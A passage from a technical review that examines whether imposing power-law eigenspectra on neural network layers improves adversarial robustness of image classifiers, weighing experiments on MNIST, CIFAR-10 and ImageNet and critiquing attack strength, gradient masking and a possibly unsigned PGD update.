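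where j runs from 1 to k − 1. With k = 3, 5, 10 and 20, Pope and colleagues got values of 7, 11, 12 and 13 for MNIST. A newer method, by Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also relies on ratios of distances. Across that method and three older ones, the estimates for individual digits ranged from 13 to 31.

| Images | Estimated d | Critical exponent 1 + 2/d |
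|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits together | 7–13 | 1.29–1.15 |
| MNIST, one digit at a time | 13–31 | 1.15–1.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 1.15–1.08 |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 1.08–1.05 |

The first two rows are inconsistent, because a set of images can't have fewer dimensions than one of its parts. Pope and colleagues checked their method on artificial photographs with ten adjustable parameters and recovered a dimension of about 10. But when Ong and colleagues tested the older methods on spheres of known dimension, the estimates were too low, and the error grew with the dimension. The true figure for MNIST may therefore be toward the upper end. Estimates can also depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the digit 1. Seven gave values from 7.9 to 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7.

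Whatever the exact values, an exponent of one is further below the threshold for digits than for photographs. Relative to the tenth eigenvalue, the thousandth would be half as large with a target exponent of 1.15 as it is under 1/n, and about a quarter as large with 1.29.

This correction is much too small to explain the sweep. A critical exponent of 2 would require images with only two parameters, and an exponent of 3 would require only one. The theorem only sets a minimum, so the results of Gerum and colleagues don't contradict it, but they are evidence against the additional assumption that the best code lies just above the threshold because faster decay discards useful detail.

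A layer of ordinary width has no abrupt change at the threshold anyway. Suppose d is 10, which makes the critical exponent 1.2, and take 2,000 components that vary with the image as slowly as they can. The nth component then needs a frequency of roughly n^(1/10). Adding up the components gives these average squared slopes for each unit of variance:

| Exponent | Lowest possible average squared slope |
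|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.04 |

The minimum falls smoothly as the exponent rises past 1.2, and most of the reduction comes before the exponent reaches 2. This roughly fits the sweep, although a trained layer may be far steeper than the minimum.

All these estimates of d describe unaltered images, while an attacker can change every pixel independently. Pope and colleagues similarly raised the dimension of a dataset deliberately, by adding random noise with a chosen number of dimensions. If the inputs include MNIST digits with every small change an attacker could make, d becomes 784 and the critical exponent falls to 1.003. That would seem to justify a target of 1 only for an eigenspectrum that includes the altered digits, and the penalties use only clean ones.

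### Robust networks and the macaque spectrum

Kong and colleagues measured the spectra of already trained networks rather than imposing a spectrum during training. They compared 40 ImageNet classifiers, 26 trained normally and 14 trained for robustness. Most of the robust networks were trained on adversarial images, and one was trained with a penalty on its input gradients.

For each network, they found the layer that best predicted recordings from macaque V1 and fitted the exponent of that layer's eigenspectrum. They measured robustness as accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over three ways of limiting the size of the change to the image. They kept the changes tiny because larger ones would have reduced most networks to chance accuracy. The maximum-norm limit, for example, was 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness level in a standard image.

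When two networks had the same architecture, the one with robust training generally had a higher exponent, closer to the macaque's value of about 1. Across all 40 networks, the correlation between exponent and robustness was 0.362, so the exponent accounted for about 13% of the variation in robustness. When Kong and colleagues used a different regression method to choose the layer, the correlation fell to 0.159, which is not statistically significant. Robustness correlated much more strongly, at 0.772, with how well a network predicted the responses of macaque neurons. Robust networks seem to resemble V1 more, but the exponent captures little of that resemblance.

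The exponents of the robust networks were still much less than 1. Results from these networks can show that steeper spectra correlate with robustness, but not whether the benefit would stop at an exponent of 1 or continue to 2 or 3. The findings are equally consistent with the results of the sweep and with a special role for 1/n.

Networks trained on smaller photographs can have exponents above 1 before any regularization. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* reports an exponent of 1.35 for the CIFAR-10 images and 1.40 to 1.53 for the last layers of three trained networks. A target of 1 would flatten the spectra of those layers. Image size may be part of the reason for the higher exponents, since Kong and colleagues found that the exponents of their networks fell as the images became more detailed.

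Most of the robust networks were adversarially trained, and their steeper spectra resulted from that training. The correlation therefore doesn't show that steepening a spectrum by other means would make a network robust. Robustness and a steeper spectrum could also both come from a loss of sensitivity to fine detail. Kong and colleagues found that units in robust networks responded most strongly to broader stripes than units in ordinary networks did, a pattern somewhat closer to that of macaque neurons. A network that is less sensitive to fine detail has less variance in its later components, which makes its spectrum steeper, and it gives an attacker fewer pixel-level patterns to exploit. Kong and colleagues proposed penalizing slow spectral decay to improve robustness, but did not test this penalty.

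### Networks trained one layer at a time

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, also linked layer spectra to robustness. They trained each layer of an MNIST network using its own fixed, random classifier, without sending an error signal back through every layer. Deeper layers had higher exponents and kept more of their accuracy under Gaussian noise and FGSM attacks.

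Under Gaussian noise, Jiang and colleagues saw a turning point near an exponent of 1. Below it, accuracy and the exponent fell together as the noise grew. Above it, the exponent hardly changed even under strong noise. This is limited support for 1 as a special value because they measured the exponents on the altered inputs. The noise changed both accuracy and the exponent, so the relationship doesn't show that one controls the other. With FGSM, the turning point disappeared and the relationship was no longer monotonic.

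They also attacked each layer through its own input, which is an image only for the first layer. A change of a given size could be large compared with the pixels but small compared with the activations entering a deeper layer, which would make the deeper layer look more robust. They fitted the exponent to the first ten components, which held more than 95% of the variance, but the 2020 penalty does not constrain the eigenvalues of the first nine.

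The group's newer method, in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), trains each layer to keep images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. The loss for a layer is

|D_between / D_within − r| + b · (classification loss)

where each D is a sum of squared distances between the activations for pairs of images, r is the desired ratio and b is a weight. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10, and attacked them with FGSM and Gaussian noise. The new networks were more robust than a conventionally trained one and about as accurate on clean images.

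The researchers attribute the difference in robustness to the conventional network's slower decay past the bend in its spectrum. But their method directly increases the separation between classes relative to the spread within them, which could itself make images harder to push across a boundary, and the steeper tail might be a by-product. The comparison also depends on which part of the spectrum one uses, because the conventional network's exponents before the bend rose from layer to layer.

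### Observed and imposed exponents

The strongest observational evidence for an exponent of 1 concerns accuracy. According to Gerum and colleagues, *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* found that among networks trained without a spectral penalty, the best performers had exponents near 1. They reply that successful training may produce an exponent of 1 even if forcing a network to have that exponent does not improve its performance.

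The exponent also does not determine robustness by itself. As in the whitening example, a linear step after a hidden layer can give the activations any exponent, and the next layer's weights can undo that step exactly. The network is then as robust as before.

The exponent can therefore matter only through the weights that training finds while the penalty is active. This makes the sweep better evidence than the correlations, because Gerum and colleagues set the target exponent and kept the architecture and data fixed. But they did not report how steeply their networks responded to changes in the image, so a high target may have worked by making those responses less steep. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies the exponent while holding the steepness constant.

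## Natural images and larger networks

Reviewers of the 2020 paper asked for tests on photographs. Holzhausen and colleagues in Oslo later ran one, applying the paper's penalty to a network with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10. The layer's spectrum followed a power law well, but the network was no harder to fool than an unregularized one.

### Five networks on CIFAR-10

The Oslo group compared five networks of the same form. For an image x, written as a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each network computes

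h = Wx, ĥ = ReLU(h)ⁿ, y = Aĥ + b

where ĥ holds the hidden activations and y the ten class scores. At n = 1 the hidden layer is an ordinary ReLU layer.

Four of the networks learned all their weights by backpropagation. One had no regularization, one had weight decay (an L2 penalty), one had a Jacobian penalty on the hidden layer, and one had the spectral penalty with a 1/n target.

The fifth network learned its hidden layer without labels, using a rule from *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2018). For each image, the hidden unit that responds most strongly shifts its weights toward the image, and a unit further down the ranking shifts its weights away. Only the readout A learns from labels. Some hidden units still had noisy weights after training, so the Oslo group removed them. *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness* (Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues,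 2024), the preprint of the same work, reports that this did not affect performance.

The group tested each network with random changes, FGSM and a 10-step PGD attack with steps of ε/10. They used only the test images that the network already classified correctly, so every network started at 100% accuracy. For each image, they also recorded the smallest fooling distance, which is the Euclidean length of the change at which the network first misclassifies it. This distance is comparable across the three tests, unlike ε. A random change of size ε has a length of ε, while an FGSM step moves all 3,072 values by ε and has a length of about 55ε.

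| Network | Spectrum on CIFAR-10 images | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Locally trained hidden layer | Good power law | Best in every test |
| Weight decay | Steeper than unregularized, no power law | Second |
| Jacobian penalty | Steeper than unregularized, no power law | Third |
| Unregularized | No power law | Poor |
| Spectral penalty | Good power law | Equally poor under FGSM and PGD, worse under random changes |

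The two networks whose eigenspectra fit a power law well were the most and least robust, so a good fit did not predict robustness. The slopes of the hidden layer predicted it better. They were low in the three most robust networks and highest in the unregularized one.

On MNIST, the spectral penalty did best relative to the Jacobian penalty when tested on random white noise, but on CIFAR-10 it made the network less robust to this noise than using no penalty.

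Holzhausen and colleagues rank the network with the spectral penalty last in both accuracy and robustness, so its low robustness did not come with higher accuracy. Among the other four networks, the more robust ones were less accurate, although the Jacobian penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Holzhausen and colleagues also call the locally trained network the least accurate, presumably excluding the one with the spectral penalty.

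Scoring each network only on the images it classifies correctly tends to make less accurate networks look more robust, because they are tested only on the easier images. The effect could be sizeable, since in Krotov and Hopfield's own experiments on CIFAR-10, the locally trained network misclassified 49% of test images and the conventional one 45%. Some of the locally trained network's lead may come from this selection. The selection should also have helped the network with the spectral penalty, but that network still showed no gain.

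### Smaller slopes and a folded surface

Holzhausen and colleagues suggest that the spectral penalty's smaller slopes did not help because the activations form a more strongly folded surface. The abrupt changes on their map of the slopes may be a sign of this folding.

An inequality from Yang and colleagues shows why folds could matter. Let Φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let Δ be the length of the shortest change that makes the network confuse the correct class with another. If that change is no longer than some limit R, then

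Δ ≥ θ · ‖Φ(x)‖ / max ‖∇Φ(y)‖

where the maximum runs over all images y within distance R of x. Here ‖∇Φ(y)‖ is the slope in the steepest direction, and θ is the cosine of the angle between Φ(x) and the direction along which the readout separates the two classes. With θ = 0.5, activations of length 10 and a steepest slope of 5, no change shorter than 1 can fool the network. A layer that is gentle at x but steep nearby gets a much weaker guarantee, since the maximum includes the steep part.

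A simpler explanation is that the penalty may shrink the slopes and the activations together, which, by the inequality, would leave the guarantee unchanged. The Oslo group mapped the slopes without dividing by the size of the activations, so the map can't rule this out. The abrupt changes favour the folding account, as does a second map, in which the network's decisions change steeply close to the photograph. But both maps cover only one random plane through one image.

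Weight decay may have outperformed the Jacobian penalty for a related reason. In a layer of this form, the sum of the squared slopes is

Σ σ′(hᵢ)² ‖wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the list of weights into unit i and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. A ReLU unit that is off at a given image has σ′ = 0, so the Jacobian penalty doesn't touch its weights there, and an attack may then switch the unit on. Weight decay shrinks the weights of every unit whether it is on or off.

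### Where the power law came from

On white noise, the regularized layer's spectrum was flat, while the locally trained layer's spectrum still followed a power law. Holzhausen and colleagues define the spectrum using the weighted sums h, before the activation function. White noise has the identity matrix as its covariance, so the covariance of h is WWᵀ, and a flat spectrum means that the weights respond about equally to all the directions they pick up. Most of the decay in the regularized layer's spectrum on photographs must therefore have come from the photographs themselves.

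An untrained layer with random weights also had a power-law spectrum on CIFAR-10 and a flat one on noise, and the Oslo group noted that the regularized layer closely resembled it. So a layer can match the target spectrum without having learned anything useful about images.

Weights of this kind also defend poorly against random changes. Suppose photographs varied along only 100 input directions. A layer that responded equally to 2,000 directions, including those 100, would pick up 20 times as much of a random change (in squared length) as a layer that responded only to the 100, but it would respond no more strongly to photographs. This could explain why the network with the spectral penalty did badly on random changes, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

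Krotov and Hopfield's rule discourages such wasted sensitivity. When a unit wins the competition for an image, its weight Sⱼ on pixel j changes in proportion to

xⱼ − h·Sⱼ

If the pixel is blank, xⱼ is zero and the weight shrinks. Pixels near the edges of MNIST images are almost always blank, and Krotov and Hopfield found that the locally trained network's weights on them went to zero, while a network trained by backpropagation kept full-sized weights there. On CIFAR-10, the locally trained weights formed patches of continuous colour, while those trained by backpropagation looked speckled.

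However, the locally trained network may also have had a different activation function. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, Krotov and Hopfield used an ordinary ReLU in the conventional network and n = 10 in the locally trained one. If the Oslo group did the same, the activation function may account for part of the difference.

### Whether the penalty had a fair test

The Oslo group's batches of 1,000 images may have been too small for the 2020 method. The group did not state the hidden layer's width, saying only that unstated settings follow the works they cite. Krotov and Hopfield's CIFAR-10 networks had 2,000 hidden units, which is a plausible width here because the Oslo spectra continue past the 800th component. At the 2020 ratio of 1.5 images per neuron, a layer that wide would need 3,000 images per batch.

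The damage depends on how the code estimates the spectrum. If the directions are held fixed, each variance estimated from a batch of 1,000 has a typical error of only about 4%. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the Oslo code, *BioInspiredRobustness*, describes the penalty as a modified version of the 2020 implementation but doesn't list the modifications.

The batch size is unlikely to explain the negative result, because the penalty still produced a good power law on photographs. Small batches might be why the exponent ended up further from 1 than the group expected, but they don't explain why a layer with that power law was as easy to fool as one without it.

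Other differences from 2020 are harder to dismiss:

- The 2020 network with one hidden layer used sigmoid units, whose slope never exceeds 1/4 and falls toward zero for large inputs. A penalty that pushed units into that flat range would make small attacks less effective. ReLU units have no such range on the active side.
- The 2020 network also used batch normalization, which made the penalty more effective. The Oslo network had none.
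- Krotov and Hopfield trained their conventional CIFAR-10 network at an initial learning rate of 0.004, which is 40 times the rate in the 2020 experiments. If the Oslo group adopted it, the frozen directions would have gone out of date much sooner.

The 1/n target may also have been wrong for these images. In the small convolutional network that Gerum and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, robustness was highest at exponents near 3. The Oslo results also suggest this, since weight decay and the Jacobian penalty both produced steeper spectra and more robust networks.

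The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that a 1/n spectrum doesn't make a simple network robust on photographs. It doesn't directly contradict the MNIST results, because the group didn't repeat those experiments with its own setup. It also leaves open whether a steeper target would have worked.

### Steering a ResNet-50

Kostousov and colleagues showed in 2026 that a spectral penalty can change the exponent of a much larger network. They trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR, which uses no labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two versions and different outputs for different photographs. They used 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 80,000 for training and 20,000 for validation.

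The 2020 method would have been impractical here. At the usual image size, the regularized layer has about 100,000 activations in the common PyTorch version of ResNet-50. A batch 1.5 times that number would be 150,000 images, nearly twice the training set. The slope penalty uses only the leading components, so it doesn't need such a large batch.

Kostousov and colleagues tried only target exponents above that of the unregularized network, and the lowest group of regularized networks had exponents of 0.3 to 0.5. The unregularized spectrum therefore probably decayed much more slowly than 1/n, as in the ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Kong and colleagues measured. The penalty made the spectrum steeper in this network but probably flatter in the 2020 network with one hidden layer.

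They then compared the networks' activations for 3,200 images with recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system than V1. The recordings predicted 12% of the variance in the unregularized network's activations. That figure rose with the exponent, with no special advantage near 1, and reached 29% in the steepest group (exponents of 1.2 to 1.6).

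Prediction in the other direction, from the network's activations to the recordings, got worse. The harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%. Those figures imply that the activations went from predicting more than 40% of the variance in the recordings to predicting about a third. Kong and colleagues had found that robust networks were better at predicting neurons in V1, so this decline gives no reason to expect more robustness. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different brain areas and kinds of training.

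In one group of networks, the penalty changed more than just the exponent. Kostousov and colleagues regularized these networks to roughly the exponent they would have had without the penalty, and the recordings predicted their activations less well than the unregularized network's. How well the activations predicted the recordings depended more on the penalty's strength than on the exponent. The penalty's strength also mattered under attack in Gerum and colleagues' dense networks, so if an experiment reports only the exponent, the penalty's own effects can be mistaken for effects of the exponent.

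### Penalizing the weights instead

Yang and colleagues did make a larger network harder to fool. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that they too call spectral, but it acts on weight matrices:

(γ/2) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where σₗ is the largest singular value of the weights in hidden layer l, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The sum leaves out the readout.

The penalty follows from their inequality, which calls for a small ‖∇Φ‖. As long as the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1, a signal can grow by at most a factor of σₗ in each layer, so

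‖∇Φ(y)‖ ≤ σ₁ · σ₂ · σ₃ · …

If each of four hidden layers has a largest singular value of 3, the slope can't exceed 81. Reducing each value to 2 lowers the limit to 16. This limit holds at every possible image, including altered ones, whereas penalizing the exponent of an eigenspectrum provides no comparable limit.

The penalty probably helps because it acts only on the direction that each layer stretches most. The activations can stay large along the other directions, so the steepest slope falls relative to the length of the activations. Shrinking all the weights together would not help, because the activations would shrink too.

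On MNIST, Yang and colleagues used a network with 2,000 hidden units, the same width as in the 2020 experiments. They measured fooling distances for 1,000 test images with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. The penalty increased the distances and slightly lowered accuracy. An older version of the penalty, which also penalizes the readout, increased the distances less and lowered accuracy more. When they replaced the readout with a new one trained on the same hidden layer without a penalty, the network remained more robust than the unregularized network and matched its accuracy.

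The new readout shows that the robustness came from the hidden layer, where advocates of a 1/n spectrum also expect it to arise. But Yang and colleagues obtained this robustness by limiting how far the weights can stretch a signal, without setting a target for how variance falls across the components.

### Missing tests on larger networks

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a ResNet, a transformer or any other network on the full ImageNet dataset with a penalty on its activation spectrum and then attacks it. The attack tests of such penalties cover only small dense and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The evidence on full ImageNet is a weak correlation between spectral exponent and robustness, which Kong and colleagues found in networks that others had trained.

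The closest recent work, *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, doesn't fill the gap because its main experiments use small dense networks and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to the size of an MNIST digit, and set no target for the spectrum. The bend in the resulting spectra persisted in wider networks but changed when the researchers destroyed the images' spatial structure while keeping their statistics. An exponent that works for one set of images may therefore not suit another.

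The networks of Kostousov and colleagues would be a convenient place to start because they share an architecture and a training set, and their exponents range from 0.3 to 1.6. Testing their robustness would require training a classifier on top of each network and attacking it. The test would also need to include the networks whose exponent the penalty barely changed, to separate the effect of the exponent from that of the penalty.

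## How strong the attacks were

Testing with a weak attack can only overestimate a network's robustness, so weak attacks are a bigger problem for the positive results on spectral penalties than for the negative one. Holzhausen and colleagues fooled their spectrally regularized network easily, and a stronger attack could only have lowered its measured robustness. The gains reported in 2020 and 2022 might shrink or disappear under stronger attacks.

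| | Nassar and colleagues (2020) | Gerum and colleagues (2022) | Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD | FGSM, PGD | FGSM, PGD |
| PGD steps | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.01 | ε/10 |
| Sign in the printed PGD formula | No | No | Yes |
| Strength ε | A range, shown only in plots | Mainly 0.05 or 0.1 on MNIST, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 | Raised until accuracy stopped falling |
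| Starting point | Not stated | Not stated | The original image |
| Random restarts | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Black-box attacks | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Tests with random noise | Yes | None mentioned | Yes |

Nassar and colleagues don't specify in the published paper whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1, though one reviewer asked about this. Many programs rescale MNIST pixels to a standard deviation of 1, and on that scale an ε of 0.1 changes a pixel by only about 0.03 of its original range. This uncertainty wouldn't affect the ranking of the networks within the paper, but it makes the ε values hard to compare with those in other work.

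The step sizes also matter. Forty signed steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, several times the ε that Gerum and colleagues used on MNIST, which leaves room to correct a pixel that first moved the wrong way. On CIFAR-10 their ε was 0.01, the same as the step, so a single signed step would take a pixel to the limit. In the Oslo attack by Holzhausen and colleagues, a pixel reached the limit only if all ten steps went the same way, and one step in the wrong direction left it at 0.8ε. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used 20 steps of 1/255 at ε = 8/255, enough to cover the distance two and a half times.

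### Gradients that vanish

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss, so they fail if the gradient carries no useful information. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many proposed defences relied on this effect, called gradient masking, and that stronger attacks broke them.

Sigmoid units can mask gradients by saturating, which happens when the input is so large that the output hardly changes. A sigmoid unit with activation s has a slope of s(1 − s). At an input of 20, the slope and the gap between s and 1 are both about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer rounds s to 1 and can get a slope of exactly zero. A tanh unit reaches this point at an input of about 9. If every hidden unit is this saturated, the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

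The network may still be easy to fool even if attacks that follow the gradient fail. Suppose a sigmoid unit adds up 784 pixels with weights of size 0.1, and the sum for some digit is 0.2. Changing every pixel by 0.0051 in the right direction lowers the sum to −0.2, and the activation falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by 100 raises the original sum to 20, where the gradient vanishes. The same change to the image now takes the sum from 20 to −20 and the activation from almost 1 to almost 0. The unit is far more fragile than before, but an attack can't find this change by following the gradient.

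The 2020 network with one hidden layer used sigmoid units, and all the 2022 networks used tanh units. Both types can saturate, unlike ReLU units that are on, so both sets of results need a check for gradient masking.

The spectral penalty could also encourage saturation because it doesn't stop the weights from growing. In addition, a 1/n spectrum in the 2020 network needs some variance that only the sigmoid's curvature can supply, and one way to get more curvature is to push units out of the sigmoid's nearly straight middle toward its flat ends.

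Batch normalization makes complete saturation unlikely in that network. If it came before the sigmoid, as is usual, it scaled each neuron's input to a standard deviation of 1 before applying a learned rescaling. An input of 20 would then be extremely rare unless the rescaling grew a lot. Inputs of 3 would be more common, and the sigmoid's slope there is about 0.045, less than a fifth of its maximum but large enough for an attack to use. The versions that Nassar and colleagues trained without batch normalization lacked this protection against saturation.

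The locally trained network in Oslo has a similar weak point. If its hidden units raised their input to the tenth power, as in Krotov and Hopfield's CIFAR-10 network, a unit with an input of 0.1 would have a slope of 10⁻⁸, while one with an input of 1 would have a slope of 10. A gradient-based attack would then get almost no information about units that are weakly active but could become strongly active after a modest change. But gradient masking can't explain the network's whole lead, because it was also the most robust to random changes, which don't use gradients.

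### A missing sign

Nassar and colleagues and Gerum and colleagues both print the PGD update in this form, where Π again returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the limit:

δ ← Π( δ + 0.01 · ∇L )

The standard attack uses sign(∇L) instead of ∇L. Without the sign, each pixel moves by 0.01 times its gradient, which can be a tiny distance.

Take a classifier with two classes, and let the correct class lead by 5 points. Raising a pixel by 1 changes the lead by 0.1 in one direction or the other, and there are 784 pixels. The network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.9933. The gradient of the usual loss at each pixel has size

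0.1 · (1 − p) ≈ 0.00067

so an unsigned step moves the pixel by less than 0.00001. After 40 steps, each pixel has moved by about 0.00027, and the lead has fallen from 5 to 4.98. With the sign and an ε of 0.1, every pixel reaches its limit after ten steps, the lead falls by 7.84, and the network gets the image wrong. FGSM also succeeds, in one step. The unsigned attack uses less than 0.3% of the change it is allowed.

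To reach an ε of 0.1 in 40 unsigned steps, a pixel would need an average gradient of 0.25, more than 350 times the gradient in this example. The unsigned attack does worse against more confident networks.

Both groups released their code, and its attack function would show which version they ran. The printed formula alone does not show that the attacks were faulty, because researchers sometimes omit the sign as shorthand. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, also print PGD without it, although their 50-step attack was strong enough to make a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy collapse. The settings also suggest a signed attack, since Mądry and colleagues used the same 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and their steps were signed.

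Forty unsigned steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 times the largest gradient at that pixel during the attack. Raising ε beyond that distance has no effect, so a plot of accuracy against ε would level off, probably well above zero. But the reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues described curves that kept falling to zero accuracy under FGSM and PGD. For most of the networks, such curves are hard to reconcile with an attack that barely changed the pixels.

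The exception was the network with the Jacobian penalty, whose curve stayed high and never reached zero. An unsigned attack could produce this pattern, because its step length would depend on the size of the gradient, which the penalty shrinks. A simpler explanation is that the network was more robust and the plot stopped at too small an ε.

In 2022, Gerum and colleagues also found that a strong penalty clearly helped their convolutional network on MNIST against PGD but not against FGSM. This is odd because PGD is normally the harder attack, and it is a reason to check the PGD attack. If the PGD steps were unsigned and the strong penalty made the gradients smaller, PGD would have become weaker while FGSM kept its full strength. PGD may also have worked properly and revealed a difference that FGSM did not. In the dense networks, the two attacks gave similar patterns, which would be surprising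 if one of them had hardly changed the images.

A missing sign would not affect the FGSM results, which include the gain for the 2020 network with one hidden layer and the advantage of steeper spectra in the 2022 dense networks. Gradient masking could affect the results for both attacks.

### The reviewer's case against masking

The same reviewer of the 2020 paper saw no reason to suspect gradient masking, because accuracy fell to zero as ε grew and the sensitivity maps looked meaningful.

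The fall to zero rules out the most extreme kind of masking, in which the gradients are exactly zero, because neither attack would then change the image at any ε and accuracy would stay the same. Any working attack should eventually reduce accuracy to zero, since an ε of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey.

But a network with partly masked gradients can reach zero accuracy too. Suppose all the pixels matter equally, and the gradient gives the right direction for only 60% of them. The other 40% work against the attack, so its net effect is 20% of what it could be. The attacker then needs an ε five times as large to fool the network. The accuracy curve stretches to the right but still falls to zero, just as it would for a network that really was more robust. Zero accuracy at large ε therefore doesn't show that the attack was close to the best possible one at small ε, which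 is what matters.

The sensitivity maps are weaker evidence because they show how the eigenvalues of the last hidden layer change with each pixel, while the attacks follow the gradient of the classification loss. A smooth map suggests that the hidden layers still pass on useful gradients, but it is little evidence that the gradient survives the final step from class scores to probabilities, where a very confident network can lose most of it.

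The tests with white noise support the reviewer's conclusion better. The deeper networks with a spectral penalty on every layer classified noisy digits more accurately than the unregularized ones. Adding noise requires no gradient, so gradient masking can't have caused that gain. The penalty seems to have produced some real stability, although withstanding noise is much easier than withstanding an attack.

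The reviewer also proposed plotting FGSM and PGD on the same axes to confirm that PGD lowers accuracy more at each ε. This would quickly test for both problems, because an unsigned PGD attack would often do less damage than FGSM, and masked gradients can also change the usual ranking of attacks. In Oslo, Holzhausen and colleagues found the expected order for all five networks, with random changes doing the least damage, FGSM more, and PGD the most, so their attack was clearly working even though it was short.

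### AutoAttack

Researchers now commonly test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) used it specifically to avoid mistaking gradient masking for robustness. Its four parts are:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It follows the usual classification loss, cross-entropy.
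- APGD-DLR works the same way but follows a loss based on the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. This loss divides one gap between scores by another, so a network can't weaken the attack by making all its scores larger.
- FAB looks for the shortest change that takes the image across the boundary between two classes, instead of the worst change within a fixed limit.
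- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It needs only the network's scores, not its gradients.

Some versions replace APGD-DLR and FAB with targeted forms, which aim for particular wrong classes. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks. A network that masks its gradients may withstand the first three, but Square Attack can still succeed because its changes are large enough to move a saturated unit out of its flat region.

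Networks trained only on FGSM examples sometimes resist single-step attacks but remain defenceless against attacks with more steps, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Mehouachi and Jabari quote an example from another group's work on ImageNet at ε = 6/255. The network classified 48.55% of ordinary images correctly but only 0.08% after a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The example shows why success against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness, although networks with spectral penalties won't necessarily fail in the same way, since they weren't trained on attacked images.

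No one appears to have published a test of the 1/n penalty using AutoAttack or an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defence), so whether its gains would survive is unknown. The penalty on weight matrices has better support in this respect because Yang and colleagues tested it with an attack that uses only the network's predictions, so masked gradients can't explain its gains.

The gains can also be compared with other defenses' AutoAttack scores. The best of the defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected kept 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Single-step adversarial training, which takes little computation, can also do fairly well. Mehouachi and Jabari reached 49.62% under AutoAttack with a version of it, and on ImageNet their method kept 28.35% at ε = 4/255 under the 50-step attack. The ImageNet figure gives a sense of how much harder large photographs are,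 though it is not a record.

On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.01 roughly halved the accuracy of Gerum and colleagues' networks. That is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual limit of 8/255. At 8/255, the spectral networks would probably classify very few images correctly. Stronger attacks are therefore unlikely to change how these networks compare with the best defences, but they could change whether the penalty appears to help at all.

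### A better test

The penalty acts only during training. Afterwards the network is an ordinary one, with no added randomness or hidden filtering step for an attacker to get around, so an adaptive attack would mainly have to deal with saturated units and overconfident scores. A good test would compare regularized and unregularized networks using several attacks:

1. Run PGD with signed steps that are small compared with ε, and keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. Repeat it from at least ten random starting points. If each run has a 30% chance of fooling the network on some image, ten independent runs have a 97% chance.
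2. Repeat the attack with a loss based on the logits. In the example with a lead of 5, the gradient of the lead itself has size 0.1 at each pixel, however confident the network is.
3. Calculate the gradients with 64-bit numbers, which can still represent a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁹. If many units are saturated, divide their inputs by 10 or more while searching for an attack, then try the resulting images on the original network.
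4. Make adversarial images using an unregularized network and show them to the regularized one. If these transferred images fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing something.
5. Run an attack that uses only the network's outputs, such as Square Attack.

The last step should use changes large enough to affect the output. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the image and comparing the outputs. Each of its 100 steps averaged the results of 256 changes of size 0.001. This works when the attacker merely lacks access to the gradient. But in the saturated unit described earlier, random changes of that size would typically shift the input by about 0.3, for instance from 20 to 19.7, and the output would still round to 1. Square Attack has a better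 chance of changing the output because it changes whole patches by as much as ε allows.

The networks are small by current standards, and Gerum and colleagues trained theirs on a personal computer and a shared cluster. Rerunning the 2020 and 2022 comparisons with stronger attacks should therefore take little compute.
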